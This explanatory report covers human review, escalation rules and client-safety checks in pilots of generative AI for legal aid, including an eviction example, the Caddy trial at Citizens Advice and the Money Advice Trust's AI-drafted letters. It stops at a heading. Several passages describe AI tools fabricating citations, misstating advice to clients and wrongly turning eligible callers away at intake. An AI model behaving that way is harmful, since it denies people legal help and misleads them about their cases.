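# Human review and client safety in pilots of AI for legal services

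## Human review, escalation and the duties of legal organisations

Legal aid offices, advice charities and law firms use generative AI, software that writes text in response to a request, to interview people who need help, look up the law, and draft letters and court papers. An organisation that is unsure of such a tool can start with a pilot, a limited trial in real work that runs for a fixed period and ends with a decision to stop, change or extend it. Because the tools make mistakes that look like competent work, the organisation has to decide before the pilot starts where a person checks the output, when a matter passes from the tool to a person, and which conditions must be met before anything reaches a client.

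The pressure to try these tools comes from unmet need. *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* (Hagan and Groff, 2024) cites Legal Services Corporation figures showing that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, up from 86% five years earlier. It suggests that legal services providers start small, for instance with tenants who need repairs, before they try eviction, where the stakes are higher and the workflows more complicated. Those differences also make eviction a better example, because nearly everything that can go wrong in these pilots can go wrong in one eviction case.

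### An eviction, from first contact to filed answer

A hypothetical tenant lives in an American state that gives tenants ten days to answer an eviction lawsuit. On 10 February her landlord sent a notice demanding overdue rent within fourteen days. On 2 March a process server handed her a summons and complaint, so her answer is due on 12 March. On 6 March she writes to a legal aid office that she has "an eviction notice".

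At intake, the first step, the office's AI asks the caller where she lives, what she earns and what her problem is, then classes her as eligible or not. It could mistakenly count her brother's wages as hers, or classify the matter as a debt problem, which this office does not take. Either mistake would wrongly deny her the chance of a lawyer, and the office may never find out, because a refused caller usually leaves no open file to review.

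She gets through and uploads photographs of her papers. The AI can pull out the dates and work out the deadline. But people use "eviction notice" for both the landlord's letter and the court papers, and software that reads only the February letter will record no lawsuit and no answer date. If she does not answer by 12 March, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a hearing on her defences. At the same step, she mentions that her sister, who has no immigration status, is sleeping in the living room. If a caseworker pastes the interview into a public chatbot for a summary, that fact goes to an outside company, and nobody can reliably take it back.

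Next the AI looks for defences, perhaps the landlord's failure to fix the heating. A language model writes by continuing text in a likely way, so it can cite a judgment that no court gave, with the parties, court and year all in correct form. This is called a fabricated citation, and it is one kind of hallucination. Many legal tools try to prevent this through retrieval. They first search a collection that the organisation has approved, such as housing statutes and its own practice notes, and pass the results to the model with the question. A reviewer can then open the source passage for each claim, but the model may still misread it, and the collection may be out of date or lack the exception this tenant needs.

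The next step is the answer itself, often a court form with boxes to tick and a few lines of facts. If the draft leaves out a defence, the tenant may lose the right to raise it later. Some courts also require her to swear that the facts are true. If the AI writes that she complained about the heating by letter on 4 January when she actually telephoned, and she signs, she has sworn to something false, which the landlord's lawyer can use against everything else she says. The last step is to file the answer in the right court before the deadline, with the fee or a request to waive it, and to send a copy to the landlord's side. An AI agent, meaning software that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human involvement, could do this too. A mistake in filing is hard to undo because the court and the landlord already have the document.

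### Three safeguards against different failures

A review point is a step at which AI output cannot move on until a named person has approved, changed or rejected it. In the tenant's case, the obvious review point is the draft answer, which a housing lawyer reads alongside the summons and the interview notes before the tenant sees it. This protects her against bad drafting, but it would not have helped if the intake tool had refused her, because there would have been no draft to review.

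An escalation rule protects her at intake. This is a written condition that takes a matter away from the AI, or from a junior worker, and gives it to a more qualified person. The office might write, "Anyone who has received court papers, or whose landlord has changed the locks, speaks to a housing lawyer the same day, whatever the eligibility result." The rule applies even if the AI has asked every question properly and made no mistake. But it fails if neither the software nor a member of staff recognises that the photograph shows a summons.

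A client-safety check is narrower than a lawyer's review. It is a test that output or a conversation must pass before it can affect a client. One such check recalculates the deadline from the service date on the summons and blocks the letter if it gives a different date. In another, someone reads each factual sentence of the answer aloud to the tenant, who confirms or corrects it before she swears to it. The date check catches a wrong deadline that a tired lawyer may miss. But a draft can pass both checks and still omit the defence that would have won, so the reviewing lawyer must consider which defences apply.

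So an office cannot use one of these safeguards as a substitute for the others. It also has to check for confidential information before the caseworker types anything into the tool, because a lawyer who reviews the answer on 11 March cannot undo a breach of confidence that happened on 6 March.

### How many errors get through

Reviewers miss things. An office can estimate how much they miss from a simple relation:

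escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Outputs are the drafts or answers that the tool produces in a given period. A harmful error is one that could damage the client's case or safety if nobody corrected it. For simplicity, we count at most one per output. The error rate is the share of outputs with a harmful error, and the catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. An escaped error is a harmful error that passes review and reaches the client, the court or the other side.

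In a hypothetical pilot, a tool drafts 500 letters a month, and 30 of them (6%) contain a harmful error. Reviewers catch 80% of the bad letters, so they correct 24 and miss 6. The supplier then improves the model and halves the error rate to 3%. Reviewers who seldom meet a mistake may start to read faster. If their catch rate falls to 60%, they still miss 6 of the 15 bad letters, and clients are no safer than before. If the office then doubles the volume because the tool seems so good, reviewers miss 12 bad letters each month. The reviewers in this example show over-reliance, which means accepting AI output without the checking that its error rate calls for.

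A single catch rate can also mislead, because it hides which kinds of error reviewers miss. Suppose that 20 of the 30 bad letters cite the wrong section of a statute and 10 omit a defence, and that reviewers correct 19 of the wrong citations and 5 of the omissions. They have still caught 24 out of 30, or 80%, but five of the six errors they missed are omitted defences. This pattern seems likely enough in practice, because reviewers can look up a citation they see in the letter but have to realise for themselves that a defence is missing.

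The relation holds only for output that somebody reviews. Staff will catch no wrong refusals at intake unless they look at refusals. If they read a random one in ten and spot 80% of the wrong ones they read, they catch 8% of all wrong refusals. An office will not know these rates until it measures them, for instance by planting known mistakes in test drafts.

### Why the lawyer stays responsible

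In the United States, the starting point is the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with changes. The association's ethics committee applied them to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under Rule 1.1, on competence, a lawyer must reasonably understand what the tool can and cannot do and check its output; how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Under Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering her information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Rule 1.4, on communication, requires the lawyer to tell the client about the AI if she asks, and even if she doesn't ask when its output will influence a significant decision in her case. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make managers responsible for supervision,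 which includes having policies and training for lawyers, paralegals and caseworkers.

Later opinions have mostly extended this reasoning to newer tools. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (Formal Opinion 2026-01) is based on the view that existing ethical duties apply to AI and that AI creates no new ones. The opinion also covers AI agents, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

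California has gone into more detail about agents, after the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar in August 2025 to consider them. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), a staff report, sets out guidance that the bar's trustees approved in May 2026. It gives client intake as an example of work an agent might do. Lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review, and they must increase their oversight as they give it more autonomy. The guidance plainly rules out letting an agent file the tenant's answer before a lawyer has read it. How it applies to intake is less clear. Adding up the tenant's wages looks clerical, but deciding that her problem is a debt and not an eviction comes close to a legal determination,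 and her access to a lawyer depends on that decision.

California has not yet changed its rules. In March 2026 a committee of the bar proposed new comments to six rules, which LawNext reported under the headline *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The version the committee approved in June is less absolute. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over what goes into the tool and what comes out, but its express duty to verify applies to cited authorities, whether they are given to a court, a client or an opponent. The State Bar's *Public Comment* page still listed the proposal as open for comment until 12 January 2027, so the wording may change again.

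Solicitors in England and Wales have much the same duties. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) issued a warning notice in August 2026, having received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) points out that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. It cites paragraph 3.2 of the solicitors' code for competent and timely service, 3.5 for supervision and 6.3 for confidentiality. Paragraph 8.6, the code's counterpart to the American rule on communication, requires that clients be in a position to make informed decisions about how the solicitor will handle their matter. The SRA does not treat a paid subscription as proof that client data is safe. It wants firms to satisfy themselves that the data stays in a secure environment, that outsiders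 cannot reach it and that nobody trains a model on it without authority. It also warns that carelessly entering information into an AI tool may permanently waive legal professional privilege, the client's right to keep communications with a lawyer out of evidence.

The other English change came from a case about staff, not software. In *Mazur* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that staff who are not authorised lawyers may carry out litigation tasks under an authorised person's direction and control. The SRA then rewrote its supervision guidance, expanding it from nine pages to 24. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that a solicitor may delegate through a set work process instead of file by file, provided there are clear escalation procedures and staff refer non-standard issues upwards. The SRA would not accept a solicitor with their own caseload reviewing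 the work of ten paralegals only every few months. *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur* (Taddia, 2026) reports that in some cases the supervisor may need to be aware of every file. According to the summary of the guidance in RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), structures that exist only on paper are not enough.

Firms may use AI to support supervision under that document's short guidance on the subject, but an authorised person must remain accountable for the process and the work. Still, a firm that replaces a paralegal with an AI tool would struggle to justify a weaker escalation rule than the paralegal had. The SRA has already required one firm built around AI to accept specific conditions. Professional duties determine who is responsible for errors that review misses, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed fabricated citations, but these duties do not establish what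 share of errors review catches.

### Legal information and legal advice

Most of these duties arise once somebody is acting as a lawyer for a client. Tools that the public uses directly are often limited to legal information in an attempt to avoid creating that relationship. Information is a statement about law or procedure that is the same for everyone, such as "In this state a tenant has ten days to answer an eviction lawsuit." Advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends a course of action, as in "You received the summons on 2 March, so file by 12 March, and raise the broken heating."

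In the United States, the line between legal information and legal advice has legal force because states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law. Hagan and Groff found that legal aid organisations struggle to tell where the line falls when a tool serves the public. They consider this a harder question, and perhaps a greater obstacle, than lawyers' own use of AI. Unlike a printed leaflet, which stays general, a chatbot that asks for the date on a summons and answers with a due date has applied a rule to a person's facts, even if it displays a disclaimer to the contrary. Hagan and Groff see regulatory sandboxes as one way forward. In a sandbox, the authorities relax certain rules for a supervised trial and regulate each service according to its risk. Utah had one, and in late 2024 Minnesota was planning another for AI that helps people without lawyers.

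The law in England and Wales reserves certain activities, such as conducting litigation, to authorised people. It leaves most general legal advice open to anyone, though fields such as immigration have separate regimes. An adviser in a charity may therefore advise a tenant without being a solicitor, and may fall outside the SRA's codes. In that case, the charity has to write its own supervision rules, whereas a law firm would take them from its regulator.

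The distinction between legal information and legal advice matters less for client safety than for licensing. If the chatbot tells every tenant in the state that they have fourteen days, it is giving only information, but the tenant in our example still misses her deadline. Client-safety checks on deadlines should therefore cover both information and advice.

### Risk tiers and what they leave open

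Another way to divide the work is by risk. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, a partnership of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American court-improvement body, and the Thomson Reuters Institute, published guidance in August 2025 that sorts AI uses into four tiers. Its *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) pairs the tiers with two kinds of oversight. A human on the loop supervises the output generally, while a human in the loop checks and revises the output before use and makes the final decision. The last column below applies the tiers to the tenant.

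| Tier | Examples in the guidance | Human role | Nearest step in the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Meeting summaries, first drafts of emails | On the loop | Internal note of a staff meeting about her case |
| Moderate | Research on a reliable platform, routine procedural filings | In the loop | Search for the law on repairs |
| High | Drafting a substantive legal brief | In the loop; a person makes every final legal determination | Choice and wording of her defences |
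| Unacceptable | Automated decisions on housing, health or family relations | AI must not decide, even with a person in the loop | Possibly an automatic refusal at intake |

Two steps in her case are hard to place in the Consortium's risk tiers. Her answer may be a tick-box form, which looks like a routine filing, but she can give up a defence by how she completes any box, so it is safer to treat the form as high risk. Intake is harder to classify. The Consortium rates client-facing tools, including intake screeners, as moderate to high risk, but it rates automated decisions about housing and other matters with potential for material harm as unacceptable. An office's refusal does not itself evict a tenant, but it may settle the outcome for one with six days left. An organisation could reasonably decide to let its AI accept callers but never turn them away.

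The Consortium leaves most of the detail to the user. It calls for specific thresholds for hallucination rates but names no figure. It requires a human in the loop for both moderate and high risk, but does not specify how long that person should spend or whether they must open every source. It says the level of oversight for client-facing tools "will vary". It warns that even a first draft by AI can subconsciously influence the person who decides, which is a reason to doubt that a human in the loop is enough protection. It also asks for repeated testing after launch, since both the law and the models change.

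Some of this vagueness may be unavoidable. *When Courts Meet GenAI* (Thomson Reuters Institute, 2026) describes a team that tried to sort AI uses into traffic-light colours for guidance to people without lawyers. The team found this very difficult, even after several drafts, because the same use can move from low to high risk depending on the context. An office assigns a tier to a type of use, but a client's situation can change in the middle of a conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a broken boiler on Monday may upload a summons on Thursday. The chatbot's tier stays the same, so the office needs an escalation rule to get that person to a lawyer.

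## Caddy at Citizens Advice: a supervisor approves every answer

Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities that give free advice in England and Wales, had an experienced person check every answer from Caddy, an AI assistant for its advisers. This meant it did not have to sort the answers by risk. Citizens Advice SORT, the local group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, had a prototype running in around four weeks. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services, then helped turn it into a version other offices could use. That took about a year, mainly because people were working on it in their own time, roughly two days a week. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice SORT gave this history in *Building Caddy*, a set of answers that the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO) published online in March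 2025.

Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a hard question messaged a supervisor, who identified the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand grew, the group had too few supervisors to answer trainees promptly, and clients waited, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, an account of a talk Pearson gave the same month.

### From the adviser's question to the client

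Suppose a client phones because the Department for Work and Pensions has stopped her disability benefit. The adviser types a question into Caddy, which runs inside the chat software the office already uses. Caddy searches sources that Citizens Advice has approved, which in the pilot were the government website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own reference material. A language model (Anthropic's Claude, when Pearson described the system) then drafts a reply with links to the relevant pages.

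The draft goes to a supervisor, who can edit it in a box and click thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer with anything the supervisor added. After a thumbs down, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, as i.AI explains in its documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. Caddy has no contact with the client, so the adviser explains the answer to them in the adviser's own words.

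A rejected draft does little harm, because the adviser still gets guidance from a supervisor. The greater danger is that the supervisor approves a bad draft, but mistakes can also enter before or after the review. A claimant usually has one month from the date on the decision letter to ask the department to look again. If the adviser asks only whether a client can challenge a decision, and leaves out that the letter is 26 days old, Caddy may draft a good general answer and the supervisor may rightly approve it without knowing that the client has only a few days left. After the review, an adviser in a hurry may tell the client that she has a month from today, and nobody checks what the adviser says on the phone. Advisers therefore need a client-safety check of their own, such as asking for the date on the letter before typing anything.

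### The rules and the people consulted

Citizens Advice set four rules at the start. Clients always speak to a human, and a supervisor reviews every response the AI generates. Caddy uses only trusted sources approved beforehand, and advisers know when they are using information that came from AI.

The last rule covers advisers but not clients. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told Sky News in March 2025 that callers "won't know" that the person helping them is using AI, and he presented this as an advantage. Many advisers are not lawyers, so professional duties to keep clients informed may not bind them. Some clients would presumably still want to be told. In a poll of 3,014 people for *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a report for AdviceUK, a separate network of around 700 advice organisations, 74% said they would worry about incorrect or misleading advice from an AI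 tool. The respondents were thinking of a tool they would use themselves and might worry less about one with a supervisor behind it, but clients can't make that judgement unless they are told that their adviser is using AI.

Requiring a supervisor to approve every answer has a legal purpose as well as a practical one. Organisations that give immigration advice in the UK need accreditation. When asked how Caddy fits with this, Pearson said that it does not directly provide advice, because a supervisor working within the organisation's accreditation validates every response. An office that dropped the supervisor for immigration questions could no longer make that argument.

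Members of the public also reviewed Caddy, through a citizens' panel on AI that Manchester Metropolitan University had been setting up independently. The university recruited people, taught them about AI at "boot camps", and then showed them projects including Caddy so that they could comment on the features, risks and ethics. Separately, the Caddy team did some consequence scanning, in which the makers of a product try to foresee its effects on people, including unintended harm. Both exercises are sensible before a pilot, but the public accounts of Caddy leave out which harms the team foresaw and what it changed in response to the panel, so it is hard to know whether either exercise affected the safeguards. Another organisation that copies them could record, beside each harm it foresees, the rule or check meant to prevent it. It could then see that a harm such as "the adviser misstates a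 deadline" had no safeguard, and add one, such as asking for the letter's date.

### What the trial measured

Caddy started at two centres in Greater Manchester, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*. The published figures come from a later pilot that ran for four to six weeks in six local offices, which i.AI calls a randomised controlled trial in its project summary, *Caddy*. Supervisors passed 80% of responses to advisers without revision, and a response took about four minutes to generate, validate and return. Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in the advice they gave, and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that these results come from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy.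 In the same article, Andreas Varotsis, i.AI's head of AI capability, called the results initial and "not perfect", but thought they suggested that Caddy works.

There does not seem to be a full public report of the trial, so the comparison with the control group is difficult to interpret. It is unclear from the summaries whether i.AI randomised advisers, calls or whole offices, how many advisers were in each group, and how the control group got its answers. "Twice as likely" could mean a rise from 20% to 40% of advisers or from 45% to 90%. Advisers with Caddy also received a draft that a supervisor had already approved, so some of their extra confidence may have come from hearing back from a supervisor quickly. An office could get some of the same benefit by hiring another supervisor.

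Advisers also self-reported their confidence and whether clients' problems were resolved. An adviser who has passed on a wrong answer with a supervisor's approval has good reason to feel confident, and may well believe that the client's problem is solved. Somebody would have to follow up with clients some weeks later to find out whether it was.

Accounts of the time saved differ because they measure different things. Stanford Law School reports that the time to get a response fell from ten minutes to four (it calls this a 50% drop, but it is 60%). Sky News reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. VUX World's podcast *Responsible AI, Real Results with Citizens Advice*, with Pearson as its guest, gives a 50% cut in average handle time, which is the time staff spend on each contact. The four-minute response and the four-minute call are hard to reconcile, since a call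 in which the adviser waits four minutes for Caddy must last longer than that. Sky's average may include many calls in which the adviser had nothing to ask, or somebody may have mixed up the two measures. None of these figures measures how long a supervisor spends on each question, which is what an office with too few supervisors most needs to know.

### Why 80% approval is not 80% accuracy

Stanford Law School takes the 80% approval figure to mean that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times". But an approval rate counts what supervisors accepted. It includes any errors they missed, and it leaves out any sound drafts they rejected for some other reason, for instance because the draft was too long to use on a call. Three hypothetical offices, each with 1,000 drafts and an approval rate of 80%, can have quite different results for clients:

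| Office | Drafts with a harmful error | Of these, rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Drafts approved | Harmful errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| B | 250 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 50 |
| C | 120 | 108 | 92 | 800 | 12 |

The tool is right 80% of the time only in office A. In office B it is right 75% of the time, and 50 bad answers reach advisers. In office C it is right 88% of the time, so the approval rate understates its accuracy, but 12 bad answers still reach advisers. The Caddy trial could resemble any of these offices.

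The approval rate can also rise because supervisors have stopped reading closely. If the catch rate in office B falls from 80% to 40%, supervisors reject only 100 of the 250 bad drafts and approve the other 150. The approval rate rises from 80% to 90%, which would look like an improvement in a report to funders, even though supervisors are approving three times as many bad drafts. An office can only tell whether the drafts have improved or the review has become less careful by checking the approved answers again, for example by having a second expert mark a sample without knowing what the supervisor decided.

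On its web page *Building better frontline services*, i.AI gives a newer figure, saying that Caddy has earned "a 90% approval rating from advisers". Advisers receive the answers, so their rating presumably measures whether they like the tool. The difference between this figure and the earlier 80% does not show that supervisors now reject fewer drafts, or that the drafts have become more accurate.

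Supervisors did not pass 20% of answers, which the team traced partly to the sources. The two websites were good but did not always cover specialised welfare and debt questions. Vague or incomplete questions from advisers also produced worse answers. The team planned to add more trusted sources, train advisers to write better questions and have Caddy ask follow-up questions. Follow-up questions look particularly useful for client safety, since Caddy could ask for the date on the decision letter if the adviser forgets it.

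### What was wrong with the Money Advice Trust's letters

The Money Advice Trust, the charity that runs National Debtline, asked its reviewers for more detail than a thumbs up or down. After an advice call, National Debtline sends the client an automated "confirmation of advice" letter with the advice and recommended next steps. People across the debt advice sector find such letters too long, too complex and too generic, according to *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026). The Trust used a grant from the Money and Pensions Service, a public body, to have an AI model write a more personal letter from the call transcript and the client's record.

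Twenty advisers took part in each of two pilots. They judged 191 letters in the first and 370 in the second, after the developers had refined the model. Joseph reports that over 45% of the letters were ready to send unchanged and that a further 47% needed only minimal edits that took less than two to three minutes. Advisers rated the remaining 7.3% unsuitable to send even with a quick edit.

The Money Advice Trust published the advisers' more detailed findings in a set of slides, *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026). A letter could have more than one fault, so the figures in each column add up to more than 100%.

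| Advisers' judgement of the letter | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Did not correctly replay the advice given | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Left out something it should have included | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Included something it should not have | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Had inaccurate or confusing language | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| Had none of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The developers reduced unwanted content and misreported advice, but omissions stayed at about one letter in eight. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to spot, and refining the model may not reduce the need to check for them.

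The most worrying figure is the 18.9% of letters that got the advice wrong, because it is much larger than the 7.3% that advisers thought a quick edit couldn't fix. Advisers must have rated most of the letters with misreported advice as fixable within a few minutes or fine to send. Those ratings are reasonable as a measure of how much work a letter needs, but the time an edit takes is a poor guide to the harm it prevents. Suppose an adviser told a client to keep paying her council tax and offer less to her credit card company, and the letter reverses the two. The adviser can correct this in seconds, but a client who follows the uncorrected letter could face a visit from bailiffs.

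The Trust would still have to review every letter to find the nearly half that are fine to send. Advisers identified the good letters by reading them, and nobody has shown a way to pick them out beforehand. If the Trust had sent every letter in the second pilot without review, about 70 of the 370 clients would have received a wrong account of the advice they were given. Advisers were also a little lenient, rating 48.1% of letters fine to send but finding no fault in only 46.2%.

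The reviewers here had taken the call, so they could notice when a letter left out something they had told the client. Caddy's supervisors cannot do this because they see only a question and a draft. But the Trust asked the reviewers whether the letter matched the advice they gave, so a letter that repeated an adviser's own mistake would pass. A careful organisation would want both the adviser and a supervisor to check at least some letters.

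The Trust has not decided how much review the letters will get once they are in regular use. Joseph writes that staff must always review the outputs, but the slides call for "some level of human oversight" and list what that level should be, and "How good is good enough?", among the questions still to be decided. The Trust also plans to test whether clients who receive the new letters do better than those who receive the old ones. Until then, the case for having advisers spend two or three minutes on many of the letters depends on the assumption, which the Trust acknowledges, that clearer letters lead to better outcomes.

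### The supervisor bottleneck and the cost of delay

Caddy was a response to a shortage of supervisors, but a supervisor must still approve every answer. How much it helps depends on how thoroughly they check. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor who needs eight minutes to research and type an answer can handle seven or eight questions an hour. Spending four minutes on each of Caddy's drafts, opening the links and comparing them with the text, would raise that to 15. Skimming each draft for a minute before approving it would raise it to 60. The lightest checking saves the most time, and a queue of waiting advisers pushes supervisors towards it. Advisers may also ask more questions once asking becomes easy.

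There may be few supervisors to hire, although hiring more would be the straightforward solution. AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) describes experienced advisers leaving for better-paid work and no clear route into the profession for newcomers.

In AdviceUK's member survey of early 2026, 51% of responding organisations said they had turned people away in the previous twelve months because they lacked capacity, and 48% had cut back their services. In its poll of the public, 31% of those who had sought free, independent advice could not get it, were still waiting, or had waited more than a month for at least one problem. AdviceUK is campaigning for more funding, and only 188 organisations, 28% of its members, answered the survey, so the true figures could be lower. The survey also does not show that a lack of supervisors was the reason people went without help.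 AdviceUK reports that nearly half of the organisations blamed reduced funding for the pressure on them. Faster answers from Caddy would not pay for an adviser to take the call. Still, it seems clear that delay harms people and that a pilot which counts only the AI's errors will miss that harm.

A hypothetical office can show roughly how the two kinds of harm compare. It receives 60 questions a day, but its supervisors can properly check only 40, so 20 clients wait or give up each day. The office considers letting experienced advisers approve 20 low-risk answers themselves. If 2% of those drafts contain a harmful error and advisers catch half of the errors, an average of one bad answer will reach a client every five working days, while 100 clients will get an answer without waiting. Many people would accept that, particularly since some of the 100 would otherwise ask a public chatbot with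 no adviser involved. (In the same poll, 35% of UK adults had already used an AI tool for advice or information on problems such as money, benefits or housing.) But if 6% of the drafts are harmful and advisers catch only a quarter of them, four or five bad answers will reach clients in the same period. The office needs to measure how often drafts are harmful and how often advisers catch them before it changes the rule.

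### Self-approval and the bank of vetted answers

Some advisers in the Caddy pilot asked to approve low-risk answers without waiting for a supervisor, and the team began to explore self-approval for experienced advisers. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as low risk. Whether a client can challenge a benefit decision is usually a routine question, but it becomes urgent when the one-month deadline is close. An adviser in the middle of a client call is badly placed to judge the risk, so supervisors would have to list the eligible topics in advance and exclude anything with a deadline, court papers or an immigration element, however simple it looks.

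The office would also need to know which advisers can spot a wrong answer. Length of service is weak evidence of this. So is a job title, since only 27% of advisers in the organisations that AdviceUK (2025) surveyed had a formal qualification, though that survey covered a different network and many unqualified advisers are no doubt very good. It would be better to test each adviser with drafts that contain known mistakes, then have a supervisor check a sample of the answers they approve. Even a good adviser who approves the answer to their own question will tend to overlook a fact they left out of the question. In Caddy as i.AI documents it, any supervisor can add another supervisor, so an office could introduce self-approval by making its advisers supervisors. The written rule on who may be a supervisor is therefore as important as the software.

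It is also unclear how much time self-approval would save. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), which describes a government experiment and credits the same Citizens Advice group as pioneers, warns that such tools save no time on simple queries that staff can already answer from memory. Low-risk questions are likely to include many of these, and an experienced adviser may not need Caddy for them.

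In the other, more ambitious proposal, Citizens Advice SORT wanted to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review, and that might eventually allow Caddy to answer clients' basic questions directly. Pearson likewise spoke of future automation for responses that are consistently correct. The idea is attractive because experts could spend an hour on one answer and use it thousands of times. But a mistake in a stored answer could do much more harm than one a supervisor misses in an ordinary draft, because it would reach everyone who asks until somebody notices it, rather than just one client.

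An office should not add an answer to the bank just because supervisors have approved it several times, since supervisors who share a misconception will approve the same mistake every time. Specialists would need to check each stored answer against the law. Someone would also have to be responsible for reviewing it by a set date and withdrawing it when its source changes, for example when benefit rates change each year. The answer would have to be given word for word, because a version rephrased by a model would not have been checked.

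Matching the stored answer to the client is harder than keeping it up to date. Citizens Advice covers both England and Wales, which have different laws on renting a home, so an accurate answer about an English tenant's notice period is wrong for a tenant in Cardiff. The system would need to establish the facts each answer depends on, such as where the client lives and what papers she has received, and pass her to an adviser if any fact is missing or does not fit the answer.

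### Caddy since 2025

In March 2025 the plan was to offer Caddy to the whole national network later that year, but it has spread more slowly. In September 2026 i.AI listed Caddy as "live" in over 40 local offices, with more than 70 others on a waiting list and a goal of reaching all 250. The page had the same numbers in July, so they may already have been out of date. Money may be part of the reason, since Pearson said in 2025 that the project had received no direct funding and would need a more robust model once it moved beyond the pilot.

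The description of the safeguard has changed too. In its summary of the trial, i.AI wrote that advisers and supervisors always review Caddy's content before anyone presents it. It now says Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed". This could be loose wording on a promotional page, or it could mean that some offices have moved to self-approval or stored answers. If they have, the 80% figure and the other trial results no longer describe the system in use, because a supervisor approved every answer in the pilot.

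Citizens Advice SORT has also built a chatbot for the public. Sparky answers general questions about energy at any hour, and the group has offered it to 15 other local offices. In its entry for Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025), the group says it has talked with the national organisation about how Sparky could contribute to "a client facing Caddy". The entry describes Sparky as having a "human-in-the-loop" system. i.AI uses the same phrase for Caddy, where a supervisor approved each answer, but in Sparky's case it means that the chatbot passes complex queries from vulnerable users to a trained adviser. A client who asks a seemingly simple question and mentions nothing that marks her as vulnerable gets her answer directly from the chatbot.

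## A housing hotline: callers the AI may not turn away

Caddy's mistakes could reach a client only through an adviser, but an AI system that answers the phone for a legal aid office talks to callers directly. Its worst mistake may be to tell an eligible caller that the office can't help her. In 2026 a team of Stanford students built such a system for a housing hotline, and during the project they changed it so that it could no longer turn anyone down.

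The hotline team was one of five in AI for Legal Help, a course that the Stanford Legal Design Lab has taught every year since 2023. The other teams built tools for eviction notices, criminal records, demand letters and court declarations. The students worked with three legal aid organisations from January to June (Hagan and Al Haider, *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report*, 2026). Most students had never built an AI tool, and most did not know the area of law. They used Replit, which writes software from a plain-language description, so every team had a clickable prototype within weeks. They spent the first quarter studying their partner's work and building, and the second mostly testing.

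None of the five tools was ready for wide release by summer 2026. In a revised version of the report, Hagan and Al Haider write that they are planning controlled pilots with the partners. Their hotline findings therefore come from simulated calls, and are mostly faults and fixes, with no error rates. According to Paladin's *Triage Referral and Intake the AI Way*, a team in Virginia is already piloting a similar voice system, which recommends where to send callers and can transfer them to an intake paralegal.

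### Five gates, taken in order

The teachers gave every team the same five "gates" for deciding whether a tool was ready for a pilot. The first, performance and accuracy, requires a tool to match answers that experts have agreed are right, with a known error rate. The second, usability and equity, requires that the intended users can finish the task whatever their language, literacy or access to technology. The third, human oversight and safety, requires that a person control every decision that could harm someone, and that the tool hand over to a person instead of deciding alone. The fourth, adoption and change management, requires a named owner, training and a place in the office's existing work. The fifth, sustainability and maintenance, requires that the tool stay accurate after its builders leave. Staff who are not engineers must be able to update the law in it, and the office must be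 able to pay its running costs.

Hagan and Al Haider suggest that most organisations need the first three gates before they try a tool on real cases, and the last two before they adopt it permanently. But a hotline seems to need to settle a staffing question from the fourth gate earlier. If the AI passes doubtful callers to a person, the office has to name that person and free up her time before the first real call.

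They also came to think that an office should take the gates in order, because the results at each gate depend on the gates before it. One team tested them in parallel. During usability testing it found an error in its rule engine, the part of the software that applies fixed rules, and had to repeat accuracy tests it thought it had finished. It lost about two weeks.

This could happen on a hotline. Suppose volunteers find the calls clear and reasonably short, and then somebody notices that the system counts a lodger as part of the caller's household. Fixing the error adds four questions about who shares money with whom. The office then has to check the eligibility results again, and the volunteers' opinions apply only to the earlier version of the call.

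The order makes less sense for some safety tests. The system's ability to recognise a caller who is thinking of suicide has little to do with how it counts a household, so an office could test that ability in the first week and again after each major change.

### Why the AI lost the power to reject

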